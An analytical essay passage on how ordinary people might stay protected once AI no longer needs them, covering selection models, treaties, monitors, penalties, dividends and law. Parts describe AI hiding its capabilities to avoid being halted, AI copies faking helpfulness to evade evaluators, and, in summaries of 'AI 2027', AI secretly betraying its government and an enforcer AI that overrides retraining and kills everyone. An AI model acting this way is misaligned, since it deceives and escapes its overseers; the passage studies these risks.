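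Even giving away a constant share cannot let a rival's lead grow forever if growth has limits. At 20 per cent a year, output grows a millionfold in about 76 years. If land and energy then ran out, a rival that gave nothing away would be about 13 per cent larger than a power that had given away 1 per cent all along, and the gap would stop widening.

The comparison also assumes that the rival reinvests everything, but selfish rulers usually spend some of their output on palaces, monuments and comfort for their friends. A ruler who spent 5 per cent of output on luxuries would grow by 19 per cent a year. After 50 years, a power that gave 1 per cent to ordinary people and reinvested the rest would be about 40 per cent larger than the luxury-loving ruler's. Selection acts against all spending that does not contribute to growth, and generosity may be one of the smaller kinds.

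Some historical evidence suggests that generous states can keep up with less generous ones. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert found that countries with large welfare states had not grown noticeably more slowly than others. But the welfare states' spending on schools, health and child care also made people more productive, which would not benefit a power that did not need its people.

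### When a lead matters

A rival's lead of 9 per cent does little harm in most of the contests described earlier. If both powers spend the same share of output on competing, the larger one wins 52 per cent of the time with a decisiveness of 1 and 54 per cent with a decisiveness of 2. A rival 2.3 times as large wins 70 and 84 per cent of the time, respectively. If each power can retaliate with enough force to make an attack pointless, neither lead matters much.

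A lead matters more while powers are still claiming unowned resources. A power that reaches the best mining sites on the Moon a month before its rivals might keep them permanently, even if its economy is barely larger. Once every site has an owner who can defend it, a power no longer gains more sites by growing slightly faster. Generous powers are therefore most at risk during expansion and where attack is easier than defence.

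### Competing now and giving later

A generous power could avoid even a small lag by postponing its gifts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued along these lines in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Selection favours those who are patient and want resources, but patient altruists want resources too, so they can compete as hard as anyone now and give later.

Christiano later called a related idea the strategy-stealing assumption, in a 2019 essay of that name. Suppose AI systems with harmful goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each part as effectively as the AI systems use theirs, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence in the long run. The other side can copy any strategy that works for the selfish side, and the two differ only in what they finally do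 with what they gain.

In the growth example, a power that gave nothing for 50 years would be as large as its selfish rival. If it then started giving away 10 per cent of its output, its gifts would be 2.3 times as large as those of a power that had given 10 per cent from the start. By its fourth year of giving, it would have given more in total than the power that had given from the start.

A thought experiment about settling space takes this reasoning to an extreme. One civilisation wants to fill the galaxies with happy people, and another only wants to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. The first civilisation's probes must also carry instructions to create happy people once the race is over, but the extra instructions might slow the probes by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, those probes would fall behind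 by a hundredth of a light-year.

The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race for resources ends long before that small difference matters. It would eventually decide the race if there were endless resources within reach. The probes could also check their instructions against spare copies, which would make accidental changes far rarer than mutations in animals.

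People alive today cannot wait 50 years to eat, so they would be best served by a cheap, fixed minimum now and much larger gifts once competition has eased. The growth example suggests that providing the minimum would weaken a power's position very little. But rulers who intend to be generous later may die, lose power or change their minds, and most signatories of the Giving Pledge have yet to keep it. Competition may also never ease enough for rulers to feel safe.

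### Where copying a rival fails

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these replies in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* He agrees that values can remain competitive even when the people who hold them do not. For example, parents who care about their children can hire a guard to protect them, and the children do not need to be able to fight. AI could similarly compete on behalf of people who contribute nothing.

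Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. The first is an arms race, in which all the rivals have a reason to agree on limits. He considers this problem easier, at least in principle, and hopes better technology will help rivals make agreements they can trust. The second, harder problem is that one side's values may give it an advantage the other cannot copy. The side with the advantage then has no reason to agree to anything.

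His clearest example is a power he compares to locusts, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. A power that wanted the galaxy for any other purpose could not copy this without destroying what it was competing for. It also could not offer the locust-like power a deal to slow down, since consuming quickly is all that power wants.

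Few human rulers resemble locusts, because most want wealth, safety or glory, which they can enjoy only if they stop investing at some point. The example better fits companies whose managers must keep expanding to keep investors, and it fits AI systems with goals of their own better still.

Other failures that Carlsmith lists apply more directly to powers run by people. A decent power may refuse to lie, steal or break treaties even if its rival is willing to. The most effective strategy might require tyranny or great suffering, which a power that cares about people would count as a loss in itself. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith doubts that this is enough evidence that no harsher system could beat them. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others, and leaders who never consider whether they are doing wrong may act faster than those who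 do.

The most relevant failure here is that a power with good values may have to protect "frail biological humans". Besides feeding and housing its people, it has to guard them against engineered diseases, blackouts and poisoned water, while a rival that cares only about its machines can leave its own people exposed. The rival can also threaten the generous power's people to extract concessions. This works only against a power that would mind losing them, so generosity weakens a power's bargaining position as well as slowing its growth.

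It is uncertain how much all this matters. If settled territory is easy to defend, a power that uses its resources for people can survive beside one that doesn't. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that defence would have the advantage in space, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk guessed that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation, far less than the 90 per cent that some pessimists expect. But the commenter agreed that the world would need serious precautions if attack had the advantage.

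### Punishing those who give nothing

Generous powers could try to make selfishness costly. Mohseni calculated how large the penalty has to be in a population of AI systems that developers copy, modify and retire. Each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A generous variant leaves people a share *x*ₐ, so it keeps 1 − *x*ₐ. A selfish variant leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* (sigma) of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − *σq*. Selfish variants spread if they keep more than generous ones, that is, if

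1 − *σq* > 1 − *x*ₐ, or *σq* < *x*ₐ.

If generous variants give up 10 per cent and monitors take half the resources of every selfish variant they catch, the monitors must catch at least one in five to cancel the selfish variants' advantage. If generous variants give up only 1 per cent, catching one in 50 is enough. The less it takes to look after people, the weaker the penalty can be. With no penalty, selfish variants still take over, but more slowly when the others give away little, because their advantage is only the share given away.

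Penalties weaken if the monitors belong to the population they are watching. Let *z* be the selfish variants' share of that population, and suppose that selfish variants do no monitoring. The chance of detection is then *q*₀(1 − *z*), where *q*₀ is the chance when everyone is generous. Selfish variants die out only while their share stays below a tipping point of

1 − *x*ₐ / (*σq*₀).

If the expected penalty starts at 10 per cent, the tipping point is 90 per cent when generous variants give up 1 per cent, and 50 per cent when they give up 5 per cent.

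This result is about AI variants and applies to human-controlled powers only by analogy. The generous powers would have to act as monitors, using tariffs, export bans or seizures as penalties. With five equal powers and a tipping point of 50 per cent, the generous ones could restrain two powers that stopped giving, but not three. The model also leaves out the burden of imposing penalties, and powerful states are hard to punish. Britain could police the slave trade largely because it controlled the seas.

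A singleton would not face this problem with other powers, but the same contest could take place among its own regions, companies or officials. Its rulers could set penalties for all of them without fear that an outside rival would gain, though they might not want to.

Mohseni also simulated a gradual transition in which AI becomes more capable and less dependent on people. With a fixed mixture of more and less caring variants, people's average well-being fell below its level before AI about three-quarters of the way through. When the variants that kept more resources could spread, this happened 68 per cent of the way through with slow selection, 49 per cent with medium and 29 per cent with fast. Mohseni chose these speeds for illustration, so the results show only that selection makes the loss come earlier.

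The temptation to leave giving to others also reduces generosity over time. Mohseni proves that if even one AI system with some resources cares too little about people, and systems grow in proportion to what they keep, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that leaves them only as well off as before AI. The systems that care most keep giving, so they shrink relative to the rest. The proof does not establish how long the decline takes or how far below that level people's share would go. If all the systems care equally, they can each give the same fraction indefinitely.

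### How much a ruler would have to care

Once people have no leverage, their position depends on how much those in control care about them. Mohseni measures this by *α* (alpha), the weight that those in control give to people's well-being, with the remaining weight, 1 − *α*, going to their own goal. When human rulers control the AI, *α* is how much they care about everyone else, so this result applies to them more directly than the result about selection does.

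In the earlier notation, a share *x*ₕ leaves people as well off as before AI, with a well-being *b*ₕ of about 0.63, and costs the controllers *κx*ₕ of output. They will think this worthwhile only if the weighted benefit is at least as large as the weighted cost:

*αb*ₕ ≥ (1 − *α*)*κx*ₕ.

Rearranging this gives the least care that could keep people as well off as before:

*α* ≥ *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + *b*ₕ).

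Since *x*ₕ is 1/*s*, what matters is *κ*/*s*, or how useful resources are to the controllers compared with everyone else.

| Controllers' output per unit of resources (*κ*) | Least *α* if *s* stays at 10 | Least *α* if *s* rises to equal *κ* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.61 |

The middle column approaches 1, which would mean caring about almost nothing except people's well-being. This happens because Mohseni assumes that the controllers' goals are insatiable. As AI improves, each unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to them, no matter how much they already have, while its value to people does not keep up. In the last column its value to people does keep up, and the care required stops rising. The approach towards 1 does not depend on the units used to measure well-being and output, but the exact figures do, so 0.61 means little by itself.

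Mohseni tested the assumption in computer simulations. Among the cases where people had the least leverage, the median care required was 0.98 if the goal became more valuable as AI grew more capable, and 0.51 if it did not.

A ruler who wanted a large house, good health and the respect of his friends would soon have everything he could use, and even a mild concern for others might then be enough for him to provide for them. A ruler who wanted to live as long as the universe could support him might always want more resources. Rivalry could make even modest rulers insatiable, since a government that fears an attack can always use another factory or weapon. This supports the reply to the case for several powers, because a singleton's ruler would have no rival to fear, although his personal wants might still be insatiable.

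### People as insurance

Selection can also favour helping people if people help in return. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI copies that share the same design. Each copy either uses an amount *c* of its resources to do something useful for people or uses all its resources to make more copies. In each generation, a shock that hits every copy at once, such as a shared software fault, occurs with probability *p*. People then help to restore some of the copies.

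Helping people slows the growth of a family of copies in normal times. But if people favour the copies that have helped them, helping saves part of the family after a shock. A family that mixes helpful and selfish behaviour can therefore outgrow one that is entirely selfish.

Suppose that only people can restore copies after a shock, that they always recognise helpful copies, and that they offer no other reward for helping. Selection then favours helping in a fraction *p*/*c* of cases, where *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation and *c* is the cost of helping, or in every case if *p* is at least *c*. With a shock in 2 per cent of generations and a cost of 10 per cent, copies help 20 per cent of the time. They stop helping altogether if they can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, or if people can tell helpful copies from selfish ones less than about 86 per cent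 of the time. People could get more help by also rewarding it in normal times, and if that extra reward covers the cost, selection favours helping every time.

Lo and Zhao find several ways the arrangement could break down. AI families may put resources into restoring themselves, and once this protects them better than spending the same resources on helping people, selection abruptly starts to favor self-reliance instead. As copies multiply, they may have to share a limited amount of human help, which gives each copy less reason to earn it. People may also stop checking which copies are helpful, because checking takes substantial resources and everyone benefits whether or not they take part.

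Selection may favour some help but not enough for people to survive. If selfish activity harms people as much as helpful activity benefits them, and AI's influence grows without limit, at least half of all AI activity must be helpful for people to survive. In the example above, the helpful share is at most 20 per cent, so the human population would eventually decline towards zero if AI could outgrow it without people's help. AI that relies entirely on people to recover from shocks is less dangerous, because it could not recover if the human population shrank too far.

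In some cases the outcome depends on luck. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52 per cent of the runs, people were secure within ten human generations, because their numbers had grown fast enough to make helping them worthwhile before AI became too influential.

Penalties do not always solve the problem. In an example where evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of copies, genuinely helpful copies do best only if the penalty for apparent selfishness removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's offspring. Below that range, selfish copies still do better. Above it, copies do better by faking helpfulness, because honest ones are sometimes punished by mistake. Mohseni's condition includes no such upper limit. The effects of control can also fade quickly once it ends. If helping reduces a copy's offspring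 by 5 per cent and brings no advantage, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish copies falls to about 8 per cent of its former value within one human generation.

Lo and Zhao model populations of AI copies and people who reproduce, so their results apply to states only by analogy, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. But the idea of insurance suggests a reason for a power to look after people it does not normally need. If all its machines shared a fault, people who could still run farms, clinics and power stations would help it recover. The power would be caring for people because they were useful, and rivalry might strengthen that reason at first, since cyberattacks would make such failures more likely. But rivals would also have more reason to build backup machines of an independent design, and a power with reliable backups would no longer need people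 even as insurance.

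## Agreements and rights that could replace usefulness

A promise could protect people after they stop being useful, as long as the ruler would lose something by breaking it. Rival powers could promise one another to spend less on competing, which would leave more for everyone else. Rulers could promise their own people an income, legal rights, or machines that refuse to carry out certain orders.

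### Limiting rivalry by treaty

When two equal powers compete for a prize of 100 in the contest model, with decisiveness set to 1, each spends 25 and keeps 25 on average. If a treaty limited each to spending 5, they would still have equal chances of winning, but each would keep 45 on average. Their combined surplus would rise from 50 to 90, and both would remain independent.

The difficulty is that cheating pays. If one power keeps to the limit while the other secretly spends about 17, the cheat wins 78 per cent of the time and keeps about 60 on average. The honest power keeps about 17. Suppose that inspectors catch the cheat with probability *q*, early enough for both powers to go back to spending 25. Cheating then pays only if

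60(1 − *q*) + 25*q* > 45, or *q* < 0.43.

So inspectors would not have to be perfect, but they would have to catch a good share of cheating before it decided the contest.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify limits on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install verification hardware in data centres and use another data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse private data without revealing it. Limits on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, would be harder to verify because governments would be very reluctant to allow detailed inspection.

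Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain this reluctance in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but the same AI can often do both civilian and military work, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI recognisable. A cartel might reduce spending on rivalry, but its members could also cooperate against everyone outside it.

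### Dividing resources before anyone has won

Powers could also agree in advance to share whatever AI makes available. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give it 10,000 units and leave the other with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

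Suppose each side cares about how many times its resources multiply, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed

√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units,

which is a fiftieth of what the deal offers. The advantage of a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. Once one side's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent, it would rather gamble than divide the resources equally, although it might accept a larger share.

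This works only if rulers would be fairly content with half. A ruler who valued every extra unit equally, as the controllers in Mohseni's model do, would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units and slightly prefer it to the deal. The deal also gives nothing directly to ordinary people, who would benefit only from lower spending on rivalry and the chance to move to the other power.

Powers with different values may have more to trade. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers whether a minority that wants to do good could get much of what it wants by bargaining with others. For example, a power that wanted to look after people could give up its claim to distant asteroids if a power that wanted only to expand left the Earth's farmland alone. But threats could undo these gains. The expanding power might threaten the farmland to get more asteroids, even if it had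 no use for the land.

Forethought suggests that powers could keep such a deal stable by growing in proportion, so that each could respond to small breaches before the other got too far ahead. They would need to see each other's strength, care about future cooperation and make sure no single breach could be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 worked partly in this way, by limiting missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable to retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

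### An enforcer with no rival

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a more powerful form of enforcement. In July 2028, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty to end an arms race and design an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce it. Consensus-1's duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only AI that abides by the treaty, at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out. They don't need to find every old chip, because once most chips run the new system, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war at home.

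Consensus-1 would end the arms race, but neither government could overrule it. It would meet one part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, the ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The treaty would determine whether it also controlled taxation and territory. If it enforced only limits on weapons, each country could keep its own laws, and people could still move from one country to the other. If it also divided resources and settled disputes, the world would in practice have one power, even with two governments.

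The treaty leads to a single power in both of the scenario's endings. In one, China's AI has secretly betrayed its government. By 2030 a bloodless coup has brought down the Communist Party, and countries are joining a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. In the other, Consensus-1 inherits harmful goals from both AI systems that designed it and kills everyone. Neither ending clearly shows what narrowly aligned AI would do, because at least one of the negotiating systems does not obey its controllers.

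A treaty enforced by people could move in the same direction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of superintelligence and require members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent it in non-member countries. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a similar proposal, considers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as ways to deal with violators. A coalition that could take such measures anywhere would have power over other states that no government has today, though it might leave most of their affairs alone.

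In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), one reader proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence that gave weight to both countries' values. The reader feared that two separate powers might threaten or fight each other as they expanded into space. Another replied that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

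### Promises from a side that is gaining power

All these agreements become harder to keep if one side grows much stronger. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how this can cause wars that leave both sides worse off. A rising state may promise to respect its neighbour's borders, but it will be free to break that promise once it is stronger. The neighbour knows this and may attack while it still has a chance of winning.

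The Lakota people of the American plains saw such a promise fail. They and their allies fought the United States until it agreed in an 1868 treaty to close its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. The treaty also guaranteed them the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land back. The treaty still had some legal force after a century, but it had not protected their land.

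Mohseni applies the same reasoning to people who are losing their usefulness. In the first of two periods, people can still halt the transition to AI that does not need them. If they let it continue, they must accept whatever they can negotiate in the second.

Suppose people's well-being was 100 before AI and is 110 under today's arrangement. Completing the transition could raise it to 150 and still leave the controllers much richer. But by then the controllers would not need people and would offer them only 60. People who foresaw this would halt the transition, and both sides would lose the gains. If the controllers could bind themselves in the first period to an arrangement worth 150, people would have no reason to halt it. People would also let the transition continue if they could rely on the controllers to care enough about them.

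The terms of an agreement depend on how strong each side is when they make it, so people can expect to negotiate better protection while they are still needed. A promise to negotiate a fair settlement after the transition would therefore be worth little. The protection also has to work against whoever controls the AI, which may later find ways around it.

People also need to know when they are about to lose their leverage. Mohseni finds that if people would halt any highly capable AI they knew about, such an AI has a reason to hide what it can do, even if its goal is to help them. If tests exposed half of all such concealment, the AI would still benefit from hiding as long as the drawbacks of hiding were less than half of the expected gain from continuing. Companies and governments that control AI could have the same reason to hide how little they need people.

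Rivalry between countries makes it harder for workers to halt AI programmes. If workers in one country stopped its programme, a rival's would continue, and the workers might fear conquest by the rival more than neglect by their own rulers. A treaty that slowed both programmes would reduce this fear. Such agreements could therefore help people get promises from their own rulers, if people used the extra time to seek them.

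### Shares in what machines earn

People could be promised a share in AI companies, which would give them an income from the machines that replaced them. A government could hold the shares in a public fund, or each person could own some directly.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, and a law sets out how to calculate the dividend. But in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, reducing the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, because the legislature must approve the money every year and the governor can veto it. Alaskans could vote against politicians who reduced the dividend, but people without any leverage would depend on those in charge choosing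 to keep paying.

Shares in people's own names might be harder to take away, but people can sell them. Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992. Inflation was very high, and many people sold their vouchers cheaply, which helped a small number of buyers gain control of large companies. A government could prevent this by giving everyone a share they could not sell.

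Owners who live on their shares also fall behind those who reinvest. Suppose AI companies earn 20 per cent a year and the richest owners reinvest all of it. If ordinary owners spend a quarter of their earnings, their holdings grow by 15 per cent a year. They become richer every year, but their holdings relative to those of the richest owners halve in about 16 years. This would do little harm if food and housing stayed cheap, but a great deal of harm if the richest owners bid up the price of land and energy.

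National funds would also leave many people out. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so governments in poorer countries may have little to tax or own. People in those countries would need a claim on foreign companies and would have to rely on foreign courts to enforce it.

### Law that protects the weak

Hanson gave a more hopeful account of property in 2009. As Mohseni summarises it, what matters most is that everyone, including advanced AI, accepts the same law, because people could then live on the income from what they own. Retired people already live this way. Younger people could overpower them and take their savings, but that would weaken the laws that protect everyone's property. Powerful owners of AI might likewise respect the property of the weak because they would need the same laws to settle disputes among themselves.

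This argument somewhat favors several powers. A singleton's ruler has no equals whose property claims he must respect, so he does not need law to keep the peace with them. But it applies best to many owners under one legal system. Treaties between independent states can protect each state's territory without protecting anyone from their own government.

Retired people also have votes, and they have children who expect to grow old themselves. If people have no such leverage, the strong may be able to weaken their legal rights without weakening anyone else's. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbade states to deny men the vote because of their race. Southern states later introduced literacy tests, poll taxes and other barriers. In Louisiana, the number of Black registered voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment was still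 formally in force, and wealthy white citizens' rights were as secure as before.

The federal government began to enforce the amendment effectively only in 1965, after a long campaign of protests, boycotts and lawsuits. The amendment helped the campaigners because they could demand that the government obey its own constitution, but they also had economic and political leverage. Constitutional rights can survive a period without enforcement, but there is little evidence that governments start enforcing them again without pressure from the people they protect.

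Mohseni concludes that binding law moves the problem to whoever enforces it. If human judges and police enforce people's rights, they need some way to make the controllers obey. If AI enforces the law, people depend on how its developers built it and on who can change it.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

AI that refused unlawful orders could be that enforcer. It would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials now give by refusing to cooperate. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and within hours legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. Developers could train military AI never to obstruct an elected legislature, so that a president could not get around reluctant soldiers by replacing them with machines.

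AI that obeyed every valid law would protect people only as well as the law did. In 1935 Germany's Nuremberg Laws took citizenship away from Jews, and such an AI would have enforced them. Developers could instead build in certain rights that no later law could remove. But this would make mistakes in the original rules hard to correct, and a future majority might have good reasons to change those rules.

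The machines would also have to refuse to help anyone replace them with more obedient ones. In *AI 2027*, a committee of technology executives and officials controls the AI, and the whole committee has to approve any change to its instructions. The AI must refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems, and every member can read the others' conversations with it. These rules stop one member from secretly taking control, but the committee could still agree to neglect everyone else, since ordinary people have no representative on it.

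A government may also punish a developer for limiting how its systems can be used. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on the use of its systems for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon. It announced limits in the same areas and noted that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But if a developer leaves, the government can turn to another supplier, so having several developers weakens the protection these limits offer unless all of them insist on the same ones.

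| Protection | Who enforces it now | Who would enforce it once people have no leverage | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | Legislators who answer to voters | Whoever controls the government | They stop or reduce the payments |
| Personal shares in AI companies | Courts and police | Courts backed by AI, or other owners who need the same law | Owners sell, or the strong exclude them from the law |
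| Constitutional rights | Judges, officials and voters | Courts that the controllers still obey | The controllers ignore or rewrite the rights |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Developers and the officials who buy it | The AI itself, if nobody can retrain it | Controllers change the law, the AI or the supplier |

### What exists in 2026

By early October 2026, governments and companies had made several new promises about AI, but few were binding. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

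A few days earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The agreement commits the two governments to talk but does not limit what either can build. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify future agreements. CNAS (2026), another think tank, expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in constant tension.

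In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Either company could withdraw its public promise, although breaking it would damage the company's reputation.

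The European Union's AI Act binds companies. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the EU postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect on 2 August. The act excludes AI used only for military purposes, so it does nothing to limit an arms race, and it gives nobody a share of AI income.

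No government appears to have passed a law giving its whole population a lasting share of the income from AI. The closest American law, passed in 2025, puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that hold shares in American companies, including those that develop AI or supply its chips. Even if each deposit grew by 20 per cent a year, it would be worth only about $27,000 after 18 years. Adults received no deposit, and Congress would have to pass another law to include children born after 2028.
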